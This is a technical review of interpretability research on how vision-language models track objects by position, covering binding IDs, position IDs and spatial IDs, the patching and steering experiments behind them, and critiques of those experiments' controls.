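If object 0 always occupies one place and object 1 the other, Δ_O is also the average difference between activations at those two places. Adding it to the sphere's tokens might change an arbitrary label from 0 to 1, or it might equally change the sphere's encoded location to the cube's. If item I encodes the cube's location, the model will choose I in either case. It would also choose I if Δ_O changed the sphere's rank to "second object", so every result in the table fits all three interpretations.

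The new shapes and colours in the estimation set show that the index is independent of content, but a location is too, so they don't rule out that the index is a location. The factorizability test doesn't rule this out either, because the cone takes the sphere's exact place, which would leave a label, a rank or a location unchanged.

In the position-independence test, "position" means a token's place in the sequence, not an object's location in the image. The intervention leaves the residual stream unchanged, and the vision encoder may already have encoded there whether an object is on the left or right. The test is therefore not evidence against a model that used location in the image to assign the IDs, or one whose IDs are themselves locations.

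Feng and Steinhardt argued informally that a model whose activations are factorizable and position-independent must be using binding IDs. Their definition requires an ID to be independent of the entity and the attribute, and a stored location meets that requirement. A model that uses a spatial index could therefore pass the tests for both properties.

In the pair of samples that the paper uses to illustrate the estimate of Δ_O, the objects appear to be numbered by their place in the image, not by their order of mention in the text. The two samples have identical texts that mention the green object first, but the green sphere is object 0 in one sample and object 1 in the other.

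If the experimenters estimated Δ_I from pairs like this one, the letter P and its place in the text would also have been the same in both samples, and only the image would have differed. Δ_I would then have to contain information the model took from the image while reading the text. That would strengthen the case for an index shared between image and text and make order of mention an unlikely explanation, but it would not show whether the index is a location or a label that the model assigns according to location.

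Changing how the objects are arranged could help show whether Δ_O encodes only "object 0" and "object 1" or encodes left and right. An experimenter could estimate Δ_O from images with one object on the left and one on the right, then apply it to images with one object above the other. The vector should still reverse the answers if it encodes only "object 0" and "object 1", but it should have much less effect if it encodes left and right, since neither object is on the left or right.

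A third object would also make the test more demanding, because with two objects the only wrong answer in the text is the other object's item. Unlike the Shapes task, some of Feng and Steinhardt's text experiments used three pairs and rotated the IDs among them, so the hypothesis had to predict which of two wrong answers the model would give.

The experiment also does not show how common the mechanism is. The master's thesis *Towards understanding Compositionality in Vision-Language Models* (Saravanan, 2025) presents the same results from the same model and adds no others. LLaVA-OneVision-7B made no errors on the unaltered task, so these results cannot show whether a faulty index causes a model to confuse objects.

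## Position IDs and the three stages of attention that use them

In the Shapes experiment, the two objects always occupied the same two places, so the index that Saravanan and colleagues found could have been a label, a rank or a location. Assouel and colleagues moved the objects and concluded that vision-language models track objects by position. They call the index a position ID. In their account, attention heads use position IDs in three stages. The heads first find the position of each object the text has mentioned, then select the position of the object to describe next, and finally retrieve that object's colour and shape.

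The preprint that Assouel and colleagues released in June 2025 studied only Qwen2-VL-7B. It centred on two stages, choosing a position and fetching the features, and put most of the evidence for the earlier matching stage in an appendix. The ICLR 2026 version treats matching as a full stage and covers seven models. It also adds tests on realistic images, on other tasks and on the kind of position that the IDs encode. A 2026 blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, describes an independent attempt to repeat the experiments, which reproduced many of the results but not all.

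### Completing a caption

The main test is a scene description task. The model receives an image of several objects and a caption that describes all but one of them, and it has to finish the caption. To do so, it must match each description to an object in the image, work out which object is left, and name that object's features without mixing in those of another object.

Suppose the image shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the caption begins "There is an orange triangle and a". The next word should be "purple". Call the left object's position ID 0 and the right object's ID 1. Assouel and colleagues describe the following process in Qwen2-VL.

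In layers 12 to 16, the ID retrieval heads act at the words "orange triangle". They match the description to the image tokens that have those features and retrieve the position ID stored there, ID 0. The heads write this ID at those words as a pointer to the object's place, not its colour or shape.

In layers 18 and 19, the ID selection heads act at the last token, "a". They take the IDs the model has already retrieved for the caption and produce the ID of the object still to be described, ID 1.

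In layers 20 to 27, the feature retrieval heads act at the same token. Their queries contain ID 1, which matches the keys of the purple triangle's image tokens, and the values of those tokens supply "purple".

Fetching the colour works like a lookback in text, with the position ID as the pointer and address and the colour as the payload. Choosing the position ID is less like the text case. In the stories about beliefs, the question named the character and the container, so the model only had to follow those references. In a caption, the model has to select an unused position based on the ones already used.

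When Assouel and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2-VL, the ID selection heads attended mainly to the caption's description of the previous object, while the feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the image tokens of the object to be described. When asked to list four objects in a two-by-two grid, the model went row by row from the upper left in every test image, though this tendency was weaker with irregular arrangements. One head in layer 17 attended from the words for an object to the image tokens of the next object in that order. The model may therefore choose the next object partly by moving to the next position in a default order, which would not require comparing all the positions each time.

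### Position first, features later

The first evidence for this sequence is correlational. Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL images of six objects, collected the activations at the last token and plotted them along their top two principal components. At layer 19, the points clustered by the position of the undescribed object, while its colours and shapes overlapped completely. At layer 27, the points clustered by colour and shape, and the positions overlapped.

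Representational similarity analysis gave more detail. If activations encode only position, the similarity between two trials should fall as the distance between their target objects grows:

similarity = 1 − distance / largest distance

If activations encode only features, the similarity between two trials should rise by half a point for a shared colour and half a point for a shared shape. Assouel and colleagues measured activations at the comma after each description in the caption. In layers 14 to 17, these activations best matched the position of the object just described. At the last token, activations best matched the target object's position in layers 18 to 21 and its features in layers 23 to 26.

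The reproduction found the same order in most respects. However, features also correlated with the last token's activations in the very first layers, which the paper's curve does not show. The captions may explain this early peak. Each dataset used a fixed set of objects, so two captions that leave out the same object describe the same remaining ones. That alone could make their activations similar before the model has used any information from the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the reproduction found a weaker match with the target's position than the paper reports.

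### Patching one head at a time

To find the heads responsible, Assouel and colleagues used activation patching on scenes with two objects. They replaced the output of an attention head in one run with its output in another and computed a causal mediation score:

s = (M(c₁*)[a₁*] − M(c₁*)[a₁]) − (M(c₁)[a₁*] − M(c₁)[a₁])

Here c₁ is the original run and c₁* is the same run with the patch. M(c)[a] is the logit of answer a in run c. The original answer is a₁, and a₁* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch. Each score is an average over 50 samples.

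The three conditions differ in what changes in the second image and in which tokens receive the patch. For the image with the orange triangle on the left and the purple one on the right, they are:

| Heads sought | Second image | Patched tokens | Predicted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The triangles swap places | "orange triangle" | Orange |
| ID selection | The triangles swap places | The last "a" | Orange |
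| Feature retrieval | A pink triangle replaces the purple one | The last "a" | Pink |

The caption is the same in every run. In the condition for ID retrieval heads, the orange triangle is on the right in the second image, so a head that retrieves its position should output ID 1. After the patch, the model should treat the right position as already described, choose the left position and answer "orange", repeating the object in the caption.

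The condition for ID selection heads uses the same images but patches a later step. In the second image, the undescribed purple triangle is on the left, so a head that selects the triangle's position should output ID 0. In the original image, ID 0 refers to the orange triangle. The correct answer is purple in both images, so the patch cannot have produced "orange" by copying the correct answer from the second run.

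In the condition for feature retrieval heads, only the target's colour changes and all positions stay the same. Patching a head that carries a position ID should not affect the answer, because the head's output is the same in both runs, while patching a head that carries the colour should change the answer to pink.

These conditions picked out the layers given above for Qwen2-VL, which closely match the layers from the similarity analysis. But the effects of single heads vary widely. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the highest scores are roughly 0.16 for ID retrieval, 1.2 for ID selection and 3.5 for feature retrieval. A score of 0.16 raises the odds of the predicted answer against the original one by only about 17%. Either many heads contribute to ID retrieval, or the model can also identify the object the caption has described in other ways.

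The predicted answer "orange" also appears in the caption, so a patch that only disrupted the choice of an object might also raise the score, by making the model more likely to repeat a word from the caption. Severe disruption seems unlikely because the patched activations come from an ordinary run with the same caption, but the scores alone do not rule it out.

In the reproduction, the same progression across layers appeared in most models, and also in Idefics2-8B. The layers of the three sets overlapped more in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision. The reproduction used only one sample per condition to limit costs, so some of the differences may be noise.

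### Relative and absolute position

Assouel and colleagues separated relative from absolute position by arranging four objects in a two-by-two block within a three-by-three grid. The block could sit in any of the grid's four corners, and it always covered the centre cell. The object in the centre therefore had the same absolute position every time, but its relative position within the block changed. For example, it was the lower right object when the block sat in the upper left corner, and the upper left object when the block sat in the lower right corner.

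In Qwen2-VL, activations for the central object fell into groups according to the arrangement. They should have looked alike in all four arrangements if position IDs encoded absolute location. Similarity analysis over all the objects also clearly favored relative position in the Qwen models and Idefics2-8B. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA 1.5 models. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's different position embeddings or its much smaller training set could explain this.

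They then ran a patching test. In the first image, the object in the centre of the grid was also at the lower right of the block, and the caption described the other three objects. They saved the output of the ID selection heads at the last token and patched it into a run on a second image. There the block sat elsewhere, and the caption left out two objects, one in the centre of the grid and one at the lower right of the block. An absolute ID should make the model describe the object in the centre, and a relative ID the one at the lower right. The results agreed with the similarity analysis, and the reproduction obtained the same results after choosing the best number of heads for each model.

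This is the best evidence so far on what the index encodes. It counts against absolute location in the Qwen models, because the central object's ID changed although the object did not move. It also counts against a label unrelated to the objects' arrangement. But it does not separate relative location from rank, because the two coincide in a two-by-two block, and a vector that meant only "the fourth object" would also pass the patching test. Removing the upper right object from one of the images would help separate them, since the lower right object would then be third in order but still at the lower right.

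### Editing the IDs directly

Assouel and colleagues also estimated the IDs by averaging and steered the model with the difference. They used 200 computer-generated scenes, each with two animals of different colours on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. The images included shadows and occlusion. The animals' positions varied, but one was always clearly further left.

The researchers subtracted the average for the original ID, added the average for the target ID, and scaled the change by a strength α. When a caption began "There is a red dolphin and a", replacing the other animal's ID with the dolphin's should make the model describe the red dolphin again. They edited the outputs of the ID retrieval and ID selection heads, but edited the queries of the feature retrieval heads because, under the hypothesis, these heads use the ID to search the image.

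The edit succeeded in more than 79% of cases for every set of heads in all seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. Each success rate is for the best setting found in a search over the edit's strength and the number of heads, from two up to 100 or 200. The paper does not mention using separate images to choose the setting and measure the result, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

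It also reports no control edits with random vectors of the same length, which both Feng and Steinhardt and the Shapes experiment included. This control would be useful because the predicted answer again repeats the caption, and a strong enough disturbance might have a similar effect. In the reproduction, the edits to the ID retrieval heads did not work well in the LLaVA models.

Another experiment avoids the problem of repetition by asking directly for a colour, as in "what is the color of the square". The colour that the hypothesis predicts after the edit appears nowhere in the question. Assouel and colleagues swapped the IDs of two objects in the keys of their image tokens:

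K̃₀ = K₀ + α(d₁ − d₀)

K̃₁ = K₁ + α(d₀ − d₁)

K₀ and K₁ are the keys of the tokens that cover each object, and d₀ and d₁ are the average keys for the two IDs. The values stay the same, so the square's tokens still contain the square's colour. If the feature retrieval heads use position IDs to find objects, their attention should go to the other object and retrieve its colour. With α fixed at 2, the swap was highly effective in all six models the paper reports.

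In the preprint, Assouel and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL with four objects in a grid. They swapped the keys in layers 21 to 28, where they had found the feature retrieval heads. The model then gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair. Swapping keys only in earlier layers, or in all layers, was far less effective. This dependence on layer fits the proposed sequence, since the swap should matter only where heads use the ID to find features.

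The reproduction could not obtain this result. The LLaVA models ended their output without naming a colour, so the reproduction added "Answer:" to the question. The swaps still worked less well than in the paper, and using 36 samples instead of one to score the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B did not help. The post suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the wording of the question and on how the experimenter assigns tokens to objects. Assouel and colleagues conclude from the swaps that position IDs are local to an object's image tokens, but Cui and colleagues dispute this.

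### The same IDs in other tasks

If position IDs are a general way of indexing objects, IDs from one task should work in another. Assouel and colleagues estimated position IDs from the scene description task and applied them to questions about spatial relations, such as what colour the object directly above a given object is. They added the average vector for a position to the outputs of the top 100 ID selection heads, again with a strength of 2.

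Accuracy rose in the five models that had room to improve; Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision already answered nearly all the questions correctly. Answering the spatial questions does not involve completing a list, so the vectors must encode something more general than "the next item in the caption".

An experimenter has to know where the answer is in order to add the vector for the right position, so the edit supplies the result of the spatial reasoning and the model only has to retrieve the colour. The improvement shows that later layers can use an ID from a different task for this retrieval, not that the models became better at spatial reasoning. The reproduction had similar results except in the LLaVA models.

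Assouel and colleagues ran a test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, without knowing the objects' IDs. They assumed that the order in which a model lists objects reflects the order of their IDs. They let the model complete "In this image there is 1. a", recorded the ID selection heads just before it named the first object, and averaged the results over many photographs. They then inserted this average into a new photograph's run, just before the second object. If the model had originally listed a cat and then a mug, for example, they predicted that it would now name the cat again.

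The paper reports that the intervention worked in models from the LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL families. The first objects in different photographs lie in different places, so the averaged vector can hardly specify one location. If it is an index, it is closer to "first object" than to "object on the left". But the vector also comes from the start of a list, so it might only indicate that the model has not named anything yet. The model would then start again with the cat, without any pointer to the cat's position. The paper describes no control that would separate these explanations. In the reproduction, the LLaVA models again showed a smaller effect.

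In the last of these tests, Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to list and count between three and eight coloured shapes, and switched off some of its attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off the 250 heads with the highest mediation scores, out of 2,560, reduced accuracy to 0%. Switching off the 500 lowest-scoring heads left accuracy close to 70%.

This is weaker evidence than the large gap suggests. There were six possible counts, so guessing would be right about one time in six, and an accuracy of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. The high-scoring heads were selected for their effect on the output, so removing enough of them to make up a tenth of all heads could damage much more than counting. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would be more informative. In the reproduction, removing the high-scoring heads and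 removing the low-scoring ones had similar effects.

### A similar mechanism in Qwen3-VL

The later paper *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the missing controls, using a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its images show a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs in each pair use different images and different questions. A patch could transfer the panel's position, the requested shape, the layout of the shapes or the finished answer, and each would lead to a different output letter. None of these letters is in the question, so the model cannot produce them by repeating it.

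They ranked the heads on 200 pairs, chose how many to patch on another 100, and measured the results on 500 further pairs. They found these groups:

- Sixteen binding heads in layers 15 to 21 act at the word for the shape and find its panel. Patching their outputs made the model read the letter at the other run's position in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers.
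- Sixteen relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the position from that word to the last token. Patching their values had the same effect in 87.5% of cases.
- Thirty-two gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use the position to read the letter from the image. Patching their queries moved the answer in 74.0% of cases, and random heads never did so.

The binding heads serve the same function as the ID retrieval heads, and the gaze heads serve the same function as the feature retrieval heads. Gandikota and colleagues also found that, in the matching step, the queries specify what to look for and the keys show where it is. When they patched only the queries of eight heads at the shape word, the model searched the current image for the other run's shape in 81.0% of cases. When they gave a set of eight heads the other image's keys, the model searched the other image's layout for the current shape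 in 83.1% of cases. Patching both transferred the position in 95.0% of cases.

A question with one answer doesn't require the model to select among positions, so Gandikota and colleagues asked for the letters inside every panel with a given shape, which required the model to track its place in the list. In one test, the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. They patched the activation at the comma after these letters into another run, where the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the model had not written anything yet.

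At layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases in the patched run. This is the expected result if the comma records a place in the image up to which the list is complete, because the model would then continue after panel 4. If the comma recorded how many letters the model had written, the model would skip two matches and answer from panel 3. If it recorded which panels the model had used, the model would still start with panel 1. In layers 13 to 18, the model mostly answered from panel 3, so it seems to compute a count before it computes the place.

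From there, the model usually moves to the nearest matching panel it has not yet used. Gandikota and colleagues found no small set of heads responsible for this choice, which seems to be spread over layers 20 to 25. A few ID selection heads may be enough when there are two objects, since selecting a position then only means switching to the other one, but more of the network seems to take part when there are several candidates. Because the panels form a single row, these results also leave open whether the position is a rank or a location.

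### Are position IDs just position embeddings?

A vision-language model has built-in position codes, such as the row and column coordinates in Qwen2-VL's rotary embeddings. One could therefore object that the position IDs experimenters have found inside the network are just these codes.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) develops an argument of this kind for position vectors on the words that name objects. It assumes that the vector of an image token at patch p is a sum:

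x_p = s_p + Pψ(p) + ε_p

The term s_p stands for the content, ψ(p) is the code for the patch's position, P is a fixed matrix and ε_p is noise. When a word attends to the image, the position part of the update to its residual stream is

M Σ_p α_p ψ(p)

where α_p is the attention weight on patch p and M combines P with the head's own matrices. If the attention falls on one object, the word receives a vector that depends on where the object is. The argument concludes that such vectors will arise in any vision-language model with positional encoding. The paper also reports that the positional encodings linearly explain the vectors it finds.

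In their conclusion, Assouel and colleagues argue that the position ID mechanism involves operations that position embeddings do not provide by themselves. The model has to group the position information of all the patches that belong to one object, and the three sets of heads have to learn what to put in their queries, keys and values. Assouel and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism emerges because of the architecture, in which attention has separate keys and values, or because of the training data.

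The two positions are compatible, since the embeddings could supply the position information and training could produce the heads that use it. The experiments bear on how much training still has to explain. The key swaps changed the keys before the language backbone applied its rotary embedding. The rotation therefore still encoded each token's true position, so any change in the answer must have come from other position information in the keys. That information could still come from the vision encoder's position embeddings, because the swaps do not isolate their effect.

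The grid experiment provides stronger evidence in the Qwen models. An average of fixed codes for the central object's patches would be the same in all four arrangements, but the ID changed, so some part of the model must have taken the other objects into account. That part may have been the vision encoder, where Cui and colleagues found information about both relative and absolute position. For the LLaVA 1.5 models, which showed a weaker preference for relative position, the simpler explanation remains more plausible.

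The claim about grouping has less support. The shapes in the synthetic scenes fill neat blocks of four tokens with empty space between them, so a head could select an object's tokens by colour or shape and average their position codes. Two touching objects of the same colour, or one object partly hidden behind another, would be a harder test of whether the model assigns one ID to each object.

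## Spatial IDs carried on the words for objects

The position IDs described so far help a model find an object and report its features. Some questions are about position itself, such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", and require the model to find two locations and compare them. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen, Gkioxari and Perona argue that the model copies each object's location from the image tokens onto the word for the object, much as ID retrieval heads write position IDs at the words of a caption. They call the copied vector a spatial ID, and argue that the model then compares the locations using the text tokens.

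### Swapping activations between mirror images

Mirroring a photograph of a dog to the left of a cat changes the correct answer about the dog's position from "left" to "right", but keeps the animals and their colours the same. Kang and colleagues ran original and mirrored photographs with the same question and, one layer at a time, copied activations from the mirrored run into the original run. They did this separately for all the image tokens, all the text tokens, and the two object words alone. The photographs came from COCO-Spatial, a set of COCO images labelled with spatial relations.

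They measured the effect as a share of the change that the mirrored image causes by itself:

belief shift = (P_original − P_patched) / (P_original − P_mirrored)

P is the log-probability of the correct answer for the original image. If P is −0.2 in the original run, −2.2 in the mirrored run and −1.7 after the patch, then the patch lowers P by 1.5 and mirroring lowers it by 2, so the shift is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A shift of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model answers as if it had seen the mirrored image.

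Patching the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, which faded with depth. The effect of patching all the text tokens grew with depth. Patching only the object words mattered in a narrow band of middle layers. This is what one would expect if the location passes through those words. Before the band, the words do not yet hold the location, and later layers can still copy the original one from the image tokens. After the band, the location has already passed to other text tokens.

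As a control, the researchers used recoloured images instead of mirrored ones and got scores from about −20 to 20, which they describe as noise. This range probably comes from the formula. Recolouring a dog hardly affects whether the model places it on the left, so the denominator is close to zero and a small change in the numerator produces a large score. The control is therefore weak evidence about whether patching colour information affects the answer.

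In another version of the swap, two objects kept their places but swapped colours between the images. Patching the word "backpack" had no effect, as expected if that word holds only the backpack's location. Patching the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer, and over 100 such images it had much more influence than patching other words. Kang and colleagues suggest that each colour word holds the location of that colour, which the model matches with the location held by the object word. Location would then be the index that ties a colour to an object. But the colour word might instead hold the identity of the object with that colour, which also changed between the images. Image pairs in which the objects moved but kept their colours would help distinguish the two explanations.

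### Extracting a spatial ID

To isolate the vector, Kang and colleagues generated images of two objects on a random background, with each object in one cell of a 4 by 4 grid. They used 90 pairs of objects, four sizes and every possible arrangement, which made 86,400 images. For each image they recorded φ(o; i, j), the activation at the word for object o when the object was in cell (i, j). They then subtracted the object's average over all 16 cells and averaged the result over objects:

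Δₒ(i, j) = φ(o; i, j) − mean of φ(o) over all cells

Δ(i, j) = mean of Δₒ(i, j) over all objects

The subtraction removes what the word has in common wherever the object lies, mainly its meaning. The average over objects removes quirks of single words. Here is an invented example with two cells, two objects and activations of only two numbers:

| Word | Object on the left | Object on the right | Mean | Left minus mean | Right minus mean |
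|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 1) | (9, 3) | (7, 2) | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Cat | (0, 6) | (2, 8) | (1, 7) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The spatial IDs are the averages of the last two columns, (−1.5, −1) for left and (1.5, 1) for right. An experimenter can move the dog from left to right by subtracting the left ID from the dog's activation, (5, 1), and adding the right ID. The result is (8, 3), close to the activation for a dog that is on the right.

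Kang and colleagues also computed a horizontal and a vertical axis from the differences between cells. In the middle layers, the 16 IDs formed a rough 4 by 4 grid when projected onto these axes. The word "left" lay closer to the leftmost IDs and "right" closer to the rightmost. But in some of the 11 models, the two axes pointed in similar directions, so those models may partly confuse horizontal and vertical position.

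The IDs changed little when the researchers used far fewer pairs of objects. They also appeared when the question was only whether an object was in the image, so the models encode the object's location on its word even when the question is not about location.

A code simpler than a map of absolute location could also produce this grid. Suppose the word "dog" carried only −1 for "left of the other object", 1 for "right of it" and 0 for "same column". We can average this value over the 15 cells the other object could occupy. With the dog in the leftmost column, 12 of those cells lie to its right and none to its left, so the average is −12/15. For the next three columns the averages are −4/15, 4/15 and 12/15, so the values are evenly spaced, like the columns of a map. Comparing single images in which the dog stays put and the other object changes sides would show which code the model uses.

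### Why attention would copy position into a word

The explanation that Kang and colleagues offer starts from the sum given in the previous section, of content s, a transformed position code Pψ and noise. If attention from the word "dog" falls entirely on the dog's own patch, the word receives W(s + Pψ(i, j)), plus noise, where W combines the head's value and output matrices. The content is the same wherever the dog stands, so subtracting the average over all cells removes it:

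Δ(i, j) ≈ WP(ψ(i, j) − mean of ψ)

What remains is a linear copy of the position code, and it is the same for every object. A later layer can turn it into an answer with another linear step:

logit(left) − logit(right) ≈ (w_left − w_right) · Δ(i, j)

Here w_left and w_right are the vectors the model uses to score the words "left" and "right". If their difference lines up with the horizontal part of the ID, the model gives the right answer.

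To support this sketch, the researchers fitted a linear map from each model's position codes to its spatial IDs. With three dimensions, the map explained 85% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% in LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With two dimensions, it explained only 46% to 61%. They tested the map on the same points they had fitted it to. Because neighbouring cells have similar position codes, almost any index that varies smoothly across the image would fit fairly well. The result is compatible with a copy but does not show that the model makes one.

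Other findings suggest that this sketch is at best a partial explanation. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments indicating that the language backbone reconstructs position instead of relying on what the vision encoder supplies. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, found similar vectors when the model received a written description of the scene and no image. These vectors labelled each object by the position that the description implied, not by its order of mention. Without an image, the model has no patch position code to copy, so a language model must be able to work out such an index from words.

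### Steering and the noise baseline

To test whether models use spatial IDs, Kang and colleagues added the ID for one cell to an object's word and subtracted the ID for the mirror-image cell. On 100 COCO photographs, IDs from further right made the answer "right" more likely, and IDs from further left made "left" more likely. The effect was greatest in the middle layers, where patching the object words had also had an effect. The IDs also affected answers about whether two objects were near or far apart, and whether one object was between two others.

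The main test covered 11 models and used the IDs most likely to reverse each answer. An answer counted as reversed if the model's preference switched between "left" and "right". The median reversal rate was about 64%, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

The figure for noise is high, whereas random vectors of equal length had almost no effect in Feng and Steinhardt's text experiments or in the Shapes experiment. The size of the change probably explains the difference. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation they were changing. In a model that rescales its activations before the next layer, adding a random vector that long leaves the word's own content at only about a fifth of its normal strength. Many of the reversals under noise may therefore occur because the model has lost most of the information about which object the question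 named.

The paper argues that subtracting the opposite ID keeps the activation from growing too large. But spatial IDs are deviations from a mean, so the IDs for opposite sides tend to point in opposite directions, as (−1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1) do above. Subtracting one from the other therefore makes the change to the activation longer, up to ten times the length of the original activation.

A model reduced to guessing between two words would reverse about half its answers. The median reversal rate of 64% is not far above that, and is well below the near-total reversals that Feng and Steinhardt obtained. The direction of the vector matters, since the IDs reversed answers more often than noise did, by about 35 points at the median. Some of that gap may come from the choice of layers, because the researchers reported results for the three layers in each model where the IDs worked best and measured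 noise at the same layers.

They also tested in four models whether the location sits specifically on the object words. The table shows how often steering succeeded, in per cent:

| Model | Object-word IDs added to object words | Object-word IDs added to "left" and "right" | IDs from "left" and "right" added to object words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen 7B | 72 | 48 | 39 |
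| LLaVA 7B | 46 | 26 | 31 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48 | 15 | 19 |

Interventions work best on the object words in all four models. In the Qwen models, though, the same vectors also had a considerable effect on the words "left" and "right", which may be due to the size of the vectors or to some information spreading between words.

### Later tests with more controls

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) repeated the steering in ten models with questions about which quarter of the image contained an object. At the best layer, adding the IDs moved the answer to the intended quarter 8 to 33 percentage points more often than adding noise of equal length. Vectors for the wrong axis, and correct vectors added to the wrong word, changed the rate by about 3 points at most. These controls are good evidence that the effect depends on both the vector's direction and the word it is added to.

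Wang and Xu also varied the strength of the change by multiplying the actual difference between two IDs by a factor, which was 5 for most of their results. With a factor of 1, which matches the change caused by really moving the object, the advantage over noise was about 5 points or less in every model. A realistic change on one word at one layer therefore seldom decides the answer. Later layers may retrieve the location from the image again, or other tokens may hold copies of it.

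When they replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, the effect almost disappeared in the two models they tested. They conclude that the vectors depend on visual information. But the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account, in which later layers read the location from the word and no longer need the image. The test used only 20 examples per quarter.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. After "Let's think step by step", adding the IDs no longer changed the immediate choice of answer in eight of the ten models, measured before they had written any reasoning. When Wang and Xu let the models finish, the same steering lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three of them, so location still influenced their answers.

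Song and colleagues obtained much higher reversal rates with simple synthetic scenes. Swapping the IDs on the words for the two objects reversed 75.0% of answers in LLaVA-1.6, 93.8% in InternVL3.5 and 87.5% in Pixtral at the best layer. Random vectors of equal length and IDs computed from shuffled labels had much weaker effects. With written descriptions instead of images, the rates were 54% to 87%. In the underlying language models, before any training on images, they were 46% to 65%.

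The answer to a left-or-right question depends on which object the question is about, as well as where the two objects are. If the dog is on the left, the answer to "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" is "left", but it becomes "right" when the animals are swapped in the question. Song and colleagues found a separate direction in the activations that distinguishes the object the question is about from the reference object. They estimated this direction on synthetic scenes. Strengthening it on photographs made all three models more consistent when the question reversed the roles, although InternVL3.5 gained only half a point.

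Models sometimes read an object's location from the image tokens rather than from the words. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, patched all the text tokens of Qwen3-VL-4B with activations from a run on a different image. For questions about the relation between two objects, the answer followed the patched text tokens in 98% of synthetic images and 91% of photographs. For questions about what an object was, it almost always followed the image tokens. For questions about where a single object was, the answer followed the image tokens when the picture showed one shape on a white background, but followed the text tokens in 90% of cases when the picture was a photograph.

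This helps reconcile spatial IDs with the results of Cui and colleagues, who found that the last token can read directly from the image tokens. Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of an object next to another, whereas Kang and colleagues asked the model to compare two positions. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the two groups found different routes because they set different tasks.

### Height and depth

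A grid of spatial IDs has two dimensions, but questions about "in front of" and "behind" involve a third, depth. Kang and colleagues suspected that models use height in the image as a substitute for it. They steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs that differed only in height. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely.

The evidence that the confusion exists is clearer than the evidence for its direction. The paper's main text pairs "above" with "behind" when comparing the words' own activations, but the figure caption pairs "above" with "front". In ordinary photographs, things further away on the ground appear higher up, which would favour pairing "above" with "behind".

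Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found that models tend to treat higher objects as more distant. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% of depth questions correctly when the more distant object was higher in the image, but only 41.7% when it was lower. They also generated pictures of a tunnel, in which an object can be on the floor or the ceiling at any depth. On these pictures, the base version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the more distant object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower.

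The models may nevertheless represent depth separately. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) could decode the correct depth order from the objects' visual representations even when a model's answer was wrong. Strengthening this signal inside the model corrected some of the answers. A model may therefore rely on a two-dimensional spatial ID instead of the depth information it has.

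### Tracing errors in LLaVA and LLaMA

Spatial IDs can help locate the source of a wrong answer. The vision encoder might represent the object's location incorrectly, the language backbone might copy the location inaccurately onto the object's word, or later layers might produce a wrong answer from a correct ID. Kang and colleagues looked for these faults in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B, the two models with the most errors on COCO-Spatial.

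They first projected the activation at each object's word onto the horizontal and vertical axes to get a location for the object. In both models, the order of the two objects implied by these locations deviated more from the true order when the model's answer was wrong. The later layers apparently used the locations correctly, but the locations themselves were wrong.

Next, they blurred either the object the question was about or one of four other regions, and compared the effects on the answer. When LLaVA answered wrongly, blurring other regions tended to affect the answer more, so the model may have been relying on the wrong part of the image. LLaMA showed no such difference. The researchers concluded that LLaVA's vision encoder probably fails to detect the object properly, while LLaMA's errors more likely arise when information passes from the image to the words.

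Kang and colleagues also inserted the correct spatial IDs on the object words for synthetic images. Accuracy rose by 13.4% in LLaVA when they did this at the first layer, but only by about 1% in LLaMA, which already did well on these images. The gain in LLaVA supports the claim that wrong locations cause some of its errors. It doesn't show that the vision encoder is at fault, because placing the correct ID directly on the word would also fix an error in copying the ID. The researchers call their diagnosis preliminary and do not claim that all of a model's errors have one source.

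### Training with a spatial ID loss

Among the models Kang and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy on COCO-Spatial also responded more strongly to steering with spatial IDs than to noise. To test whether teaching a model better IDs would improve it, they then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic images, changing only the feed-forward networks in the last six blocks of its vision encoder.

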